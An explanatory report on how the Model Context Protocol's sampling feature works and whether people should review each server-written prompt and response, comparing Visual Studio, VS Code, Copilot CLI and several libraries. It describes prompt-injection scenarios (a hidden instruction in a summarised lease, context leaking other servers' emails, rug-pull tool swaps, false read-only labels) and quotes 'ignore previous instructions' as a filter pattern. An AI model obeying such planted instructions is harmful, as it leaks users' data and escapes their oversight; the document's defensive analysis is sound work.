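# Human review of server-requested model sampling in the Model Context Protocol

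## How sampling works and what the specification asks of the user

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications that use large language models to outside data and tools. A developer who builds a weather service or a file reader that follows the standard can offer it to every application that supports MCP. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) notes that the designers took part of the idea from the Language Server Protocol, which gives code editors a common way to add support for programming languages.

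In most MCP exchanges, the application sends a request and the tool responds. In sampling, the program behind the tool instead sends a prompt to the application, which runs it on its own model and returns the generated text. (The name comes from the way a language model produces text, by sampling one small piece after another from a probability distribution.) A program that a stranger may have written can therefore prompt the user's model and read the output.

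Since the protocol's first revision in November 2024, its maintainers have recommended, but not required, that a person check both the request and the response in this exchange. They deprecated sampling on 28 July 2026 but promised in the release announcement that it would keep working for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so it could be removed on 28 July 2027 at the earliest.

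### Hosts, clients, servers and tool calls

The host is the application the user works in, such as a code editor or the Claude.ai chat app. It has access to a language model and keeps the conversation history. A server is a program that offers tools or data to the host. It may run on the user's computer or a remote machine, and is often written by a third party. A client is the part of the host that connects to one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients.

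A tool is a function on the server that the model can use. In a tool call, the model outputs a request for a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and inputs, and the server runs the function and returns the result to the host. The messages use JSON-RPC, a text format that lets one program call a function in another.

Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, the full conversation stays with the host, each server receives only the context it needs, and no server can see into another. The host also handles consent and coordinates sampling, although the rules for sampling mostly address "clients" and "applications". This difference in wording matters little because the client is part of the host, and the host's developers are responsible for both.

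### Why a server borrows the host's model

A server whose only tool summarises files, for example, needs a language model. Without sampling, the server's author has to open an account with a model provider, give the server an access key, and either pay for every summary or ask each user for a key. With sampling, the author can skip these steps because the host already has a model. The host also keeps control, including over which model runs the prompt and whether the prompt runs at all.

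Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients*, the project's guide for developers, illustrates the feature with a travel server. Its tool gathers 47 flights to Barcelona, sends them to the host's model with the user's preferences (a morning departure, at most one layover), and uses the answer to present three recommendations. A second advantage, according to the guide, is that the host processes the request as a separate model call, so the 47 flights need not take up room in the main conversation, where the model can handle only a limited amount of text at a time.

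### One request from start to finish

Suppose the user of a chat program has connected the file-summarising server and types a question about what a lease says. Under the July 2026 revision, with the review the maintainers recommend, the exchange runs like this:

1. The host's model selects the summarising tool, and the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the name of the file.
2. The server reads the file. It has no model, so it returns an interim result, an `InputRequiredResult`, which contains a sampling request: the message `sampling/createMessage`, with the text of the lease and an instruction to summarise it. This ends the first `tools/call`.
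3. The client shows the sampling request to the user, who can approve it, edit it or refuse it. This is request review.
4. The client forwards the approved request to the model, and the model generates a summary.
5. The client shows the summary to the user, who can approve it or change it. This is response review.
6. The client sends the `tools/call` again, under a new request number, with the approved summary attached.
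7. The server finishes its work and returns the final result to the host.

Only steps 3 and 5 involve a person. A host could skip both, and the remaining messages would look the same to the server.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets the rules for this exchange, two of which affect what a reviewer sees. First, an interim result can hold several requests, so a person may face more than one question for a single tool call. The worked example pairs a sampling request with a form for the user's GitHub name. Second, the server can attach a string, `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged and may not inspect. The string lets the server resume its work without storing anything in between. A reviewer cannot usefully read it, but this probably matters little, because the string goes back to the server that wrote it and is not part of the prompt.

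### What the request contains

The server sets every field of the request, but the client has much more freedom to override some fields than others.

| Field | What the server supplies | What the client may do |
|---|---|---|
| `messages` | The prompt, as a list of turns with the role "user" or "assistant" | No stated freedom to alter it, but the user should be able to edit it |
| `systemPrompt` | Optional standing instructions for the model | Change or ignore it without telling the server |
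| `modelPreferences` | Suggested models, and weights from 0 to 1 for low cost, speed and intelligence | Make the final choice of model |
| `includeContext` | A request to add material from MCP servers | Change or ignore it without telling the server |
| `maxTokens` | A required upper limit on the length of the generated text | Nothing: the client has to respect it |
| `tools`, `toolChoice` | Tools the model may ask to use, and whether it has to use one | Decline support, in which case servers may not send them |
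| `temperature`, `stopSequences`, `metadata` | Randomness, strings that end the text, provider-specific settings | Change or ignore them |

In a sampling request, the server writes the "user" turns in `messages`, so the model receives the server's words where an ordinary chat would have the person's. The server can also write "assistant" turns. Turns can hold images and audio as well as text.

The server can only suggest a model through `modelPreferences`, because it cannot determine which models the host has. It lists names in order of preference, such as "claude-3-sonnet" then "claude", and the client matches them loosely. A host that has only Google's Gemini models may pick the nearest equivalent.

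The `includeContext` field has three values. With "none", the default, the client adds nothing to the prompt. With "thisServer", the server asks for context from its own connection with the host, and with "allServers", it asks for context from every MCP server the host has connected. If a file summariser sets "allServers", it asks the host to give the model material from other servers, such as a mail server, along with the summariser's own prompt. The model's answer then goes to the summariser. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that servers cannot see each other's data. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) gives the exposure of sensitive information to a server as its example of why a client might restrict the field. The maintainers began to discourage "thisServer" and "allServers" in November 2025 and deprecated them in July 2026. The first sample request in the July 2026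 text still sets the field to "thisServer", so developers who copy it will use a deprecated value.

The server receives a result with four fields: the role, the content, the name of the model that ran, and the reason generation stopped. None of them records whether a person saw the request, edited it, or changed the answer.

### Tool-enabled sampling

For the first year, a sampling request contained one prompt and returned one piece of text. The revision of 25 November 2025 added tools to these requests, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The change came from SEP-1577, a numbered proposal for developing the protocol. According to its abstract on the Model Context Protocol site, the change was meant to let servers "run their own agentic loops using the client's tokens (still under the user supervision)". In an agentic loop, a model repeatedly picks an action, receives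 the outcome and picks the next one. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which providers measure and bill a model's work.

The specification gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris and London. The server sends the question along with the definition of a tool, `get_weather`, which consists of a name, a description and the inputs the tool takes. The model first returns two requests to use the tool, one per city, and the client passes these back to the server. The server, not the host, runs the tool twice. It then sends a second sampling request containing the whole exchange so far and the two results (18°C and partly cloudy in Paris, 15°C and rain in London), and the model writes the answer. In a longer task, the model could request more tools at this point, and this cycle, called the tool loop, would repeat.

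A server may send tools only to a client that has declared support for them. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling with tools*, the text of SEP-1577, requires an error if tools are sent without that declaration. The server must match every tool request from the model with a result before the conversation continues. Both sides should limit the number of rounds in the tool loop, and a server can end the loop by setting `toolChoice` to "none" on the last round. The diagram in the specification shows the user approving the first request, the model's tool requests, the continuation and the final text.

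A sampling request can include tools that the server has not registered with the host. The July 2026 text states this explicitly, unlike the November 2025 text. The reviewer may therefore see a tool that the host has never listed for the user, and has to judge it from the name and description that the server wrote. The protocol's general advice is to treat a server's descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The tool then runs on the server, where the host cannot observe what it does.

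### The recommendation and how far it binds

The text on human review is short. The maintainers cite trust, safety and security, and write that "a human in the loop" SHOULD always be present and able to refuse a sampling request. They then list what applications SHOULD do:

- provide an interface that makes it easy and intuitive to review sampling requests;
- let users view and edit prompts before sending;
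- present generated responses for review before delivery.

The list mentions editing for prompts only. The accompanying diagram lets the user modify the response as well.

The specification capitalizes words such as MUST and SHOULD to give them the meanings defined in BCP 14, a convention of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reasons in particular circumstances, after weighing the consequences. A host that passes every sampling request straight to the model has therefore ignored a recommendation, and its developers ought to be able to explain why, but it can still conform to the specification.

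The maintainers also leave the form of review to developers, who may offer sampling through any interface because "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model". A dialog for every request would satisfy the recommendation. Asking only once, when the user connects the server, might not, because the user could not view or edit the prompts that follow.

The specification's MUST requirements are mostly technical. The client must declare that it supports sampling and respect `maxTokens`. The client and server must both handle sensitive data "appropriately", a term the specification does not define. Approval controls, message content checks and rate limits are recommendations, marked SHOULD.

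The November 2025 overview of the protocol has stricter wording. Its principles for sampling include "Users must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests", and add that users should control whether sampling happens at all, the prompt that the client sends and the results that the server can see. The quoted sentence isn't binding, although it seems to be when read alone, because its "must" is in lower case and the overview gives such words their binding sense only in capitals. Further down, the maintainers acknowledge that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level and recommend that developers build consent into their applications. The sentence is still good evidence that the designers had in mind a person approving any sampling request, not just the server that sends it. By mid-July 2026, the draft of the next overview no longer contained the principles for sampling.

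The Model Context Protocol developer guide is less strict. It introduces human control of sampling with the words "While not a requirement", and the options it lists for users include automatic approval for trusted operations. A few lines later, it says the human-in-the-loop design "ensures" that server-requested use of the model cannot compromise security or reach sensitive data without explicit consent. These passages don't fit together well, because any assurance the design offers depends on a person reviewing requests, and automatic approval removes that review.

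The developer of the host decides whether a person reviews sampling requests. Model Context Protocol's *Support for MCP client features*, a manual page for the official Go library, explains that the developer supplies a function, which the library calls whenever a server requests sampling. The function may open a dialog or go directly to the model. The manual's example returns a fixed sentence without consulting anyone. Supplying the function also makes the library declare, by default, that the client supports sampling. That declaration can list support for tools and for `includeContext`, but the specification defines no entry for human review, so a server cannot find out in advance whether a person will see its requests.

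### What changed between November 2024 and July 2026

The recommendation is worded the same in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024), from the first revision, as in the texts of June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. Later revisions changed what is reviewed and the route it takes.

| Revision | Review of requests and responses | Tools in sampling | How the request reaches the client | What the server receives after a refusal |
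|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | SHOULD | No | As the server's own request | Error −1, "User rejected sampling request" |
| 18 June 2025 | Same wording | No | Same | Same |
| 25 November 2025 | Same wording | Yes | Same | Same |
| 28 July 2026 | Same wording | Yes | Inside the result of a client's call | No message required |

The maintainers redrew the diagram and added advice on limiting rounds, but they left the four points about the user unchanged. As a result, a recommendation written for one prompt and one answer now covers tool loops of any length.

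The route changed because a waiting server needed a connection to stay open. Before July 2026, a server in the middle of a tool call sent its own request to the client and waited for the answer. Careful review by a person made that wait long. *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, another numbered Model Context Protocol proposal, warned developers that the original call stays open for as long as the user takes, that such delays "may be unbounded", and that network equipment with short time limits may cut the connection before the user responds.

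The July 2026 revision replaces the callback. According to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server now returns its request inside the result of the client's call, and the client calls again with the answer. No call stays open while the user reads, which should make slow review easier to accommodate. Users can still face some time pressure, because the maintainers advise servers to put a short expiry inside `requestState` and reject it after that. A user who takes longer may approve a request that the server no longer accepts. The Go library still uses the callback with servers that follow the November 2025 revision or an earlier one.

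Refusal works differently as a result. Under the earlier revisions, a client SHOULD answer a refused request with an error, and the sample error has the code −1 and the message "User rejected sampling request". In the lease example, the server would receive an error showing that a person had refused, and could fall back on something simpler, such as returning the first page of the file.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025) expected the client to send a response when the user refused a request, but since July 2026 the client need not send anything. The server has already returned its interim result and isn't waiting, and it MUST NOT assume that the client will supply the answer or call again. It can't distinguish a refusal from a crashed program or a user who is away. This reveals less about the user, but an honest server no longer gets a signal to try something simpler.

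A user who refuses a sampling request may be shown it again. If the client calls again without the generated text and the server cannot proceed without it, the server SHOULD return the request again, and may keep doing so until it gets what it needs. The rules for these exchanges do not require the client to record an earlier refusal. If the host's model selects the summarising tool again a minute later, the user may well see the same request. A host that wants the refusal to stand has to record it.

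## The case for reviewing every request and response

Under per-request approval, the host shows the user every sampling request and waits for a decision before the model runs. The server writes the prompt, but the user's model runs it under the user's account, and the user (or an employer) pays. If the prompt breaks the model provider's rules, the provider sees a violation by the user. It seems reasonable to let the user read the prompt before it is sent.

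The host's dialog may also be the only place outside the server where anyone can read the prompt and the answer. Sampling is a separate model call, so they don't have to appear in the conversation. The user may see only the final result, and the server controls what that contains. A host could keep a log to help someone find out later what happened, but by then the model has run and the server has the answer.

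### Why consent at installation does not cover later prompts

Users can't judge much if the host asks for approval only once, when they install the server. According to the developer blog den.dev, older versions of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, ran a local server's start command as soon as the user clicked the install button. Newer versions first show the command and ask for consent. The user then knows which program will start, but not what prompts it will send, because those don't exist yet. The file-summary server builds each prompt around a file it has just read, so even its author couldn't list the prompts in advance.

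Review matters even if the server is trustworthy, because whoever wrote the lease wrote most of the prompt and could have hidden an instruction in it. By approving the server, the user did not also approve everyone whose documents it might open.

Servers also change. An author can publish a bad update, or an attacker can take over the machine that a remote server runs on. GitHub (2026) announced in its June update that Visual Studio, which is separate from Visual Studio Code, now compares a server's configuration and a fingerprint of its files with a trusted baseline at startup, and asks the user again if anything has changed. According to Microsoft's manual page *Use MCP servers*, Visual Studio also cancels the permissions the user gave earlier when a server changes its list of tools. This is meant to prevent "rug-pull attacks", in which a server gains approval for harmless tools and then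 swaps them for others.

Neither check covers sampling prompts. An unchanged program can send a different prompt every time. The operator of a remote server can probably rewrite its code without altering anything the host could fingerprint. The tools in a tool-enabled sampling request need not be on the server's list, so a server can swap them without triggering the reset.

A user who installs a server on their own computer has already trusted it with much more than a prompt, so per-request approval offers little protection if that server is malicious. The server may be able to read the lease and send it to anyone over the internet without using the model, and no sampling dialog would show that. Approval is more useful against an honest server that opens a hostile document, a remote server that sees only what the host sends it, or any server that uses the model for work the user didn't ask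 for.

### What each check can stop

Request review happens before the model runs, so the reviewer can stop a prompt that is unrelated to the user's task, would have the model produce something harmful, or would cost a lot for little benefit. Response review happens too late to save the cost of the answer, but the reviewer can still keep the answer from the server.

How much response review protects the user depends on what went into the prompt. In the lease example, with `includeContext` set to "none", the server supplied both the instruction and the lease, and the model added only its general knowledge, so the summary can't reveal much that the server didn't already have. Response review is then mainly a check on quality. The reviewer might notice a clause that the model invented, or a hidden instruction that it copied from the lease into the summary. If missed, that instruction could reach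 the host's main model as part of the server's final result.

Now suppose the server sets `includeContext` to "allServers", the user has also connected a mail server, and the host adds recent emails to the prompt. The prompt now contains private text that the summariser has never received. A request in the lease for "any correspondence with the landlord" might get the emails into the summary. A good request dialog would show the attached emails, but the reviewer would have to guess what the model will do with them. In response review, the reviewer can read the model's text before it goes to the server.

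Users can also cause a smaller leak by editing the prompt. If a tenant adds "I am two months behind on the rent", the answer sent to the server may include this.

Deprecating the wider `includeContext` values reduces the main risk but doesn't yet remove it. The Model Context Protocol specification says that servers should not use "thisServer" or "allServers" unless the client has declared support for them through `sampling.context`, and that the maintainers will remove both values no later than sampling itself. Until then, hosts that support the values can still add context. A malicious server can ignore this advice, so the host has to provide the protection.

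A host that never adds context to sampling requests blocks the main way sampling could pass private text from elsewhere to a server, without requiring anyone's attention. This considerably weakens the privacy argument for reviewing every response. It does not affect the argument for reviewing requests, because a prompt can be harmful or wasteful even without added context.

Response review is also useful in tool-enabled sampling, where the model's response may be a request to run a tool. In the weather example, the reviewer would see the two calls to `get_weather` with their inputs. If the tool deleted files instead, this review would be the last chance to catch a wrong file name. It protects against the model's mistakes but not against a malicious server, which can run its own functions at any time.

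### A dialog for the file-summary server

The specification doesn't list what a review dialog should show. The Model Context Protocol developer guide suggests showing the exact prompt, the choice of model and the token limit. A reviewer needs somewhat more, so the table sets out a fuller dialog for the lease example, with invented values.

| What the dialog shows | In the lease example | What the reviewer could notice |
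|---|---|---|
| Server name, and the tool call behind the request | File Summariser, running its summarising tool on the lease | A server that has no part in the current task |
| System prompt | "Explain legal documents in plain English" | Standing instructions unrelated to the task |
| All messages in full, with their roles | One "user" turn, with an instruction and the whole lease | A hidden instruction, the wrong file, or "assistant" turns that the model never wrote |
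| Tools, with descriptions and inputs | None | A file summariser that brings a tool for sending email |
| Context requested, and context actually added | "allServers" requested, nothing added | An attempt to reach other servers' data |
| Model | Large model suggested, small model chosen | A needlessly expensive model, or a provider that should not see the lease |
| Token limit | 500 | A limit far above what a summary needs |

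The host has to supply the first row because a sampling request has no field for the server's name or its reason for asking. The host knows which connection the request came through, and should take the name from there and not from the prompt, where the server can write anything. It can also name the tool call. The Model Context Protocol proposal on server requests prohibits sampling outside a client request in progress, so there is always a client action to show. The rule seems to have caused developers little trouble, since a GitHub search for the proposal found one program that broke it, and that program belonged to the proposal's author.

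The host needs to display images and play audio so that the user can review them. Both arrive in base64, an encoding that turns them into long strings of letters, digits and symbols, so a dialog that prints the raw request is complete but unreadable.

Tool loops make review harder. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the list of messages should not be retained between separate requests, so the server resends the whole exchange in each round. The reviewer can judge each request by itself, but has to reread the earlier turns or trust that the server hasn't changed them. A host could help by keeping its own copy of the exchange and marking what is new or different.

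#### What editing allows

Editing lets the user fix a prompt that is mostly fine instead of refusing it. The user could delete a suspicious sentence from the lease and still get a summary, or remove bank details before the text goes to the model provider. Removing the bank details doesn't hide them from the server, which has already read the file.

Editing can also cause errors when the server isn't malicious, because the server can't detect that the user changed the prompt. If the user deletes the clause on early termination, the server receives a summary without it and may return this as a summary of the whole lease. The host's main model could then output that the lease doesn't mention early termination. A well-designed host would record the edit and show it beside the final result.

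In a tool loop, if the user deleted a tool result, such as the weather in London, but left the model's request for it, the prompt would be invalid. The user couldn't replace the result with a plain-text note, because a message that contains tool results can't contain anything else. The prompt editor would therefore need to let the user clear or replace the result's text while keeping its identifier.

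#### What a summary leaves out

A one-line summary, such as "File Summariser wants to summarise a document", would keep the dialog short and still let the user notice a request at an odd moment or from an unexpected server. However, the user couldn't find a hidden instruction or edit the prompt, and would have to trust the summary. If the server wrote it, the user would see only the server's own account, and if a model wrote it, the same hidden instruction could influence that model.

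The flight example in the Model Context Protocol guide has a similar problem. The sample prompt replaces the flight data with a note in square brackets, "47 flights with prices, times, airlines, and layovers". That is fine in a guide, but a dialog that shortened the prompt the same way would hide the text from outside companies. A dialog would probably work better if it showed a short description above the full text. It would also probably help to mark the server's instructions and the document separately where the host can tell them apart. The host still shouldn't assume that the document is harmless, because the server decides where each piece of text goes.

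The response dialog can be simpler. It needs to show the full answer, the name of the server that will receive it, and any tool calls with their inputs. If the host added context, the dialog could highlight passages in the answer that also appear in it. The guide mentions redacting sensitive information as an option, which would let the user remove a name or an account number and send the rest.

### Visual Studio and other software that asks each time

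Visual Studio, a widely used host, has well-documented per-request approval. In *Getting the most out of MCP in Visual Studio* (17 September 2025), Microsoft promised a dialog "containing all details of the request", which the user has to confirm before anything happens. Users don't have to configure anything. Microsoft gives the example of the server for Playwright, a tool for testing web applications. The server can use sampling to write test scenarios from the structure of a page.

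The announcement also tells users that the dialog appears when "Copilot determines" that a sampling call would help. Copilot is the AI assistant in Visual Studio, but the server makes that decision. A user who believes the request comes from their own assistant has less reason to read it carefully.

Neither the announcement nor the manual mentions editing the prompt or reviewing the answer. The manual tells users to "review the details and approve before the action proceeds", which covers only the request. Microsoft may have left the other features out of a short text, but Visual Studio most likely implements about half of what the specification recommends. It is stricter about how often users must approve sampling than about how often they must approve ordinary tools. The manual explains how to confirm a tool automatically for a session, a project or all future uses, but describes no such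 option for sampling.

Microsoft has since changed Visual Studio to let users answer sampling requests directly in the chat window. Its *Visual Studio 2026 release notes* (2026) list the change under version 18.1.0, of 9 December 2025, and its *Visual Studio release notes* list the same change for Visual Studio 2022. The request now appears next to the conversation that led to it, which should help the user see why it has come up.

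It is less clear whether current versions of Visual Studio still prompt the user about each request. Microsoft's *Visual Studio July Update* (2026) introduced a preview of a new agent built on the software behind GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line assistant, but did not mention sampling. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Blog*, Copilot Chat has run on that software by default since version 18.12, which Microsoft released on 10 November 2026. Copilot CLI has its own review prompt for sampling, as the release note *npm @github/copilot 1.0.13-0* records. Visual Studio therefore probably still has some form of approval, though not necessarily the one described in the manual.

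Developers who want to build per-request approval into their own host can use some existing components. The documentation of mcp-use, a library for MCP applications, describes one that queues each sampling request until someone approves or rejects it, the connection ends, or the request times out. The application must supply a complete answer to approve a request, so the developer decides whether a person reads the prompt before the model runs, the answer before it goes to the server, or both. The library also has a simpler option that passes each request directly to the developer's own function, without a queue.

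Test tools also prompt the user each time. The MCP Inspector, which developers use to test their servers, has a separate tab for sampling. When nathanArseneau (2025) proposed a new form for it on GitHub, another contributor tested the change and found that the "Approve" and "Reject" buttons still seemed to work. A smaller inspector (Hex, *lib/noizu/mcp/inspector/handler.ex*) holds every sampling request in a "Pending" tab until a person answers.

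These tools show that a server can work with a person reviewing the exchange, but they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Someone testing a server expects the request, often wrote the prompt, and is not busy with anything else.

### What per-request approval needs from the user

Reviewing every request requires the user of a chat program to be present, as a developer using a test tool already is. If a host runs a task overnight, a sampling request at 2 a.m. has to wait until morning, fail, or go through without review. A host that requires approval for each request can't offer unattended work with servers that depend on sampling, unless those servers have a fallback.

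The number of reviews also grows with the task. Each model call has one request and one response, so a tool loop with *n* calls needs 2*n* reviews. The weather example needs four and a loop with ten calls needs twenty, and approval fatigue could make the later reviews of little use.

The user also has to be able to judge the prompt. This is feasible in the lease example, at least in principle, because the task is familiar, the instruction is short, and anyone can see that a summariser doesn't need an email tool. It is much harder if the prompt contains 3,000 lines of code or a contract in a language the user can't read. Demonstrated attacks suggest that a harmful request may also look ordinary. In such cases the user can still refuse, but the server's name may be the best reason they have for doing so.

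## The case for approving a server once and checking requests by software

Under per-server approval, the host asks the user once whether a server may use the model. Later requests run without further approval, and software limits and records them. This falls short of the specification's recommendation that users can view and edit each prompt, so a developer needs a good reason to choose it. The main reason is that people can usually judge a server better than a prompt.

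### Why a server may be easier to judge

Before starting work, a user deciding whether to trust the file summariser can take their time to check who publishes it, read its source code if that is public, and ask colleagues whether they use it. When the user reviews a prompt, they have a task waiting. If they can't judge the text and decide by the server's name instead, the host might as well ask whether they trust the server.

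An organisation can also have a specialist decide which servers to approve. According to GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* (2026), administrators can connect Copilot CLI to their own registry of permitted servers, and the program then blocks all others. GitHub offers this to business customers as a public preview. One specialist can examine a server on behalf of thousands of employees, but nobody could do the same for the prompts, because they depend on the files each employee opens.

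After the user approves a server, software can count every request and search every prompt for access keys, and it applies the same rule to the four-hundredth request as to the first. The user makes only one decision for a tool loop, however many model calls it contains.

The argument for approving a server once is weakest when a trustworthy server opens a malicious document. Approving a file summariser, for example, doesn't make a lease it summarises safe. Per-server approval therefore depends heavily on how well the software checks requests. It also depends on the host asking for approval again when the server's operator or configuration changes.

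### VS Code's older controls

Visual Studio introduced a dialog for each request, while Visual Studio Code (VS Code) took the per-server approach. In *The Complete MCP Experience*, Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025) announced that servers could use the user's existing model subscription "while you maintain control over security, privacy, and costs". They illustrated this control with a list for choosing which models a server may use.

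According to VS Code's manual for server authors, *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, the user authorises a server to access models and can then restrict it to particular ones under "Configure Model Access". The editor chooses from the permitted models when it applies the server's `modelPreferences`. The "Show Sampling Requests" command opens a log.

The model list is useful for privacy as well as cost. A user with models from several providers could use it to keep the file summariser's requests from going to a provider that shouldn't see the lease. The restriction then applies to every later prompt, whereas a person reviewing each request would have to check the model every time.

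These controls belong to VS Code's Local harness. A harness is the software that runs an agent's session, passing prompts to the model and tool calls to the servers. The VS Code developers have deprecated the Local harness and plan to remove it in February 2027.

### The Copilot runtime in November 2026

The replacement is the Copilot runtime, which VS Code shares with GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. The table compares the two paths as the manual described them in late November 2026.

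| | Older editor-managed path | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | User authorises the server's access to models | Per-server approval |
| Choice of model | Editor chooses from the user's list for that server | Runtime chooses, and the older list has no effect |
| When sampling can run | No limit stated | Only during an active turn |
| Autopilot | Not described | Needs prior approval |
| Sampling log | Available in the editor | None described |

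An active turn is the period in which the agent is working on something the user has asked for. If the user asks about the lease, the file summariser can sample while Copilot prepares the answer, but not an hour after Copilot has finished. This limits when an approved server can use the model, but not what it can put in the prompt, and it restricts the server less as turns get longer.

In autopilot mode, Copilot keeps working without stopping for the user's input. The runtime cancels elicitation requests, in which a server asks the user to fill in a form or visit a web page, because they need an answer from a person. But it allows sampling if the user has already approved the server. The runtime's developers evidently don't think a person needs to see each prompt.

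The VS Code manual doesn't explain how long an approval lasts or whether the approval question shows the first prompt. It also doesn't mention editing prompts or reviewing responses.

Until February 2027, users may have both paths in the same editor and could easily mistake the controls of one for those of the other. For example, if a user has restricted the file summariser to one model in the older list, that restriction no longer applies when they switch to a session that uses the Copilot runtime. After the removal, users will have neither the list nor the editor's sampling log unless the developers build equivalents.

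### Copilot CLI from March to November 2026

Copilot CLI gained sampling in March 2026. The release note *npm @github/copilot 1.0.13-0* lists "user approval via a new review prompt", and NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.13* repeats the line for the stable version. The phrase could mean that the prompt appears for every request, or only the first time a server requests sampling.

An article on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish their own posts, claims that the user approves each request. It is weak evidence of what the prompt did, because it was written on the day of the release and gives the wrong date for sampling's arrival in the specification. It gives the summer of 2025, when VS Code adopted sampling, but the specification had included sampling since November 2024.

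By November, the documentation for the shared runtime described per-server approval. The available evidence doesn't show whether GitHub changed the behaviour in between or the March prompt worked per server from the start. The release notes for 25 to 28 November in Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) don't mention sampling. *All Classes and Interfaces*, the July 2026 reference for the Java version of GitHub's Copilot software development kit (SDK), lists a `sampling.requested` event that carries the server's raw request. An application could use this event to show the user every prompt, or to run every prompt from an approved server.

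Users of current versions should probably assume that an approved server can send more prompts without further approval. The same may be true of Visual Studio, whose Copilot Chat now runs on the same software as Copilot CLI.

### Libraries that leave the decision to a developer

Many hosts are smaller applications that developers build with a programming library. These libraries, like the official Go library described earlier, generally pass each sampling request to a callback, a function that the developer writes.

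In mcp-go, another Go library, the comments in *sampling.go* list five jobs for the callback. It should validate the request, "optionally prompt the user for approval", select a model, generate the response and return it. Asking the user is the only job marked as optional.

The advice in the library for Dart, a programming language from Google, is closer to the specification. Dart (2025) states in a comment on the request type that the client should inform the user before sampling, so that the user can inspect the request and decide whether to approve it. But the comment has no effect on the running program, and developers can ignore it.

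With mcp-use, a developer can set one callback for all servers and override it for a particular server, so a company could run requests from its own server immediately and show all others to a person. Even with the library's optional queue, the developer has to build a screen where a person approves requests or write code that approves everything.

None of these three libraries prompts a person to review requests by default. This is understandable, because a library may run in a program with no screen or user. But it means that users can't tell from an application's support for sampling whether a person reviews the requests.

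The user also cannot expect a check on the server's side. Pydantic provides a class that lets a server's author use sampling like any other model, and the class sends each request to the client without an approval step. If the author sets no token limit, the class requests up to 16,384 tokens. A reviewer who sees that limit on a request for a short summary may be seeing the default rather than an attempt to waste money.

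### Agents that run with nobody present

Another position is that an unattended agent need not ask anyone for approval if its developer has set the policy. Suppose a company's agent sorts contracts every night. The developer chose the servers, decided which folders the agent can read, and set the limits on its tools. If the host held approval requests until morning, an employee might face several hundred of them and would know less about the system than the developer.

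GitHub supports this kind of use for ordinary tools. According to GitHub's *cli command reference*, anyone who runs Copilot CLI from another program has to allow all tools without confirmation. They can still block specific tools with `--deny-tool`, which doesn't prompt them, and specific web addresses with `--deny-url`. They have to anticipate what might go wrong, because anything they haven't blocked is allowed.

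The Copilot SDK also leaves approval to the developer. The April 2026 version of GitHub's *Copilot CLI SDK for Go* (2026) required every application to supply a function for permission requests, so developers couldn't overlook the decision. However, the Java example in GitHub's introductory tutorial uses a ready-made function called `APPROVE_ALL`. That is harmless in an example that asks the model for 2 + 2, but developers often start from such examples. These functions cover the agent's own actions, and GitHub's documentation for the Rust version lists no separate optional callback for sampling.

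Organisations can partly overrule individual choices. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced that administrators can disable automatic approval across Copilot clients, including VS Code from version 1.122. The company in the example could forbid automatic approval on employees' computers and allow it only on the machine that runs the nightly job.

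The case for allowing sampling requests without asking anyone is strongest when the developer, the account holder and the owner of the data all belong to the same organisation, because the developer can reasonably consent on the organisation's behalf. The case is much weaker for a chat program sold to the public, where the developer would be consenting to the use of a customer's account and documents. In both cases, the developer sets the policy before knowing what the documents will contain.

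### What software can check and what it can miss

#### Request rate limits

A rate limit restricts how many sampling requests a server can make in a given period. It can stop a faulty server that keeps repeating the same request, and it doesn't require interpreting the prompts. The host could also limit requests per turn, which would catch a file summariser that makes fifty sampling requests to summarise one lease.

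The rate limit has to be high enough for legitimate tool loops. Even at ten requests a minute, a server can send 600 an hour, and a harmful request may need to succeed only once. If each server has its own limit, the total number of requests allowed grows as the user connects more servers. A very long prompt counts the same as a short one, so controlling cost requires a separate cap on tokens or spending.

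#### Pattern filters

A pattern filter searches a prompt or response for particular words or formats, then blocks the message, removes the match or alerts someone. It works best on text with a fixed form, such as payment card numbers and many access keys. A filter can find one of these in a 3,000-line file faster and more reliably than a person.

Filters do much worse when the danger depends on what the text means. A rule that blocks "ignore previous instructions" misses the same request when it is reworded, translated or placed in an image. It may also block a harmless article about such attacks. A filter that scans only the prompt can miss a secret that the model reproduces in its response, so the host needs to check the response too.

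The Copilot SDK gives developers several places to add filters. *All Classes and Interfaces* describes a component that can observe or replace the model requests that the runtime sends, which presumably include sampling. GitHub also documents hooks, which are functions that run at set points in a session. One hook can allow, deny or change a tool call before it runs, and another can remove secrets from the result. The second hook runs only if the tool succeeds, so developers have to handle passwords in error messages separately. All hooks are optional, and a session without them uses the default behaviour.

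#### Separation from the conversation history

The host can run each sampling request as a separate model call that contains only what the server supplied. This is probably the most dependable of the checks described here for privacy, because even a cleverly worded hidden instruction can't make the model reveal messages or emails it never received.

It doesn't cover information the server already has. When the host's main model calls the summarising tool, it writes the inputs and may include details from the conversation that the tool doesn't need. The server could put these details in its sampling prompt or send them elsewhere.

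It also does not stop a hidden instruction in the lease from reaching the main conversation through the tool's final result. In that conversation, the model can use the user's other tools.

#### Separate approval of tool use

Permission to use the model should not include permission to use tools. If the hidden instruction reaches the main conversation and the model tries to email the lease to a stranger, a host that asks separately before sending email gives the user another chance to stop it. This request is much easier for the user to judge than a prompt, because the dialog can show the recipient and the attachment.

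In the older VS Code path, a server can affect whether the editor asks the user before running a tool by using the `readOnlyHint` label to declare that the tool only reads data. For the Copilot runtime, VS Code tells server authors not to assume that this label bypasses approval, because such labels "describe behavior, not permission grants". This is safer because a malicious server can falsely label a tool as read-only.

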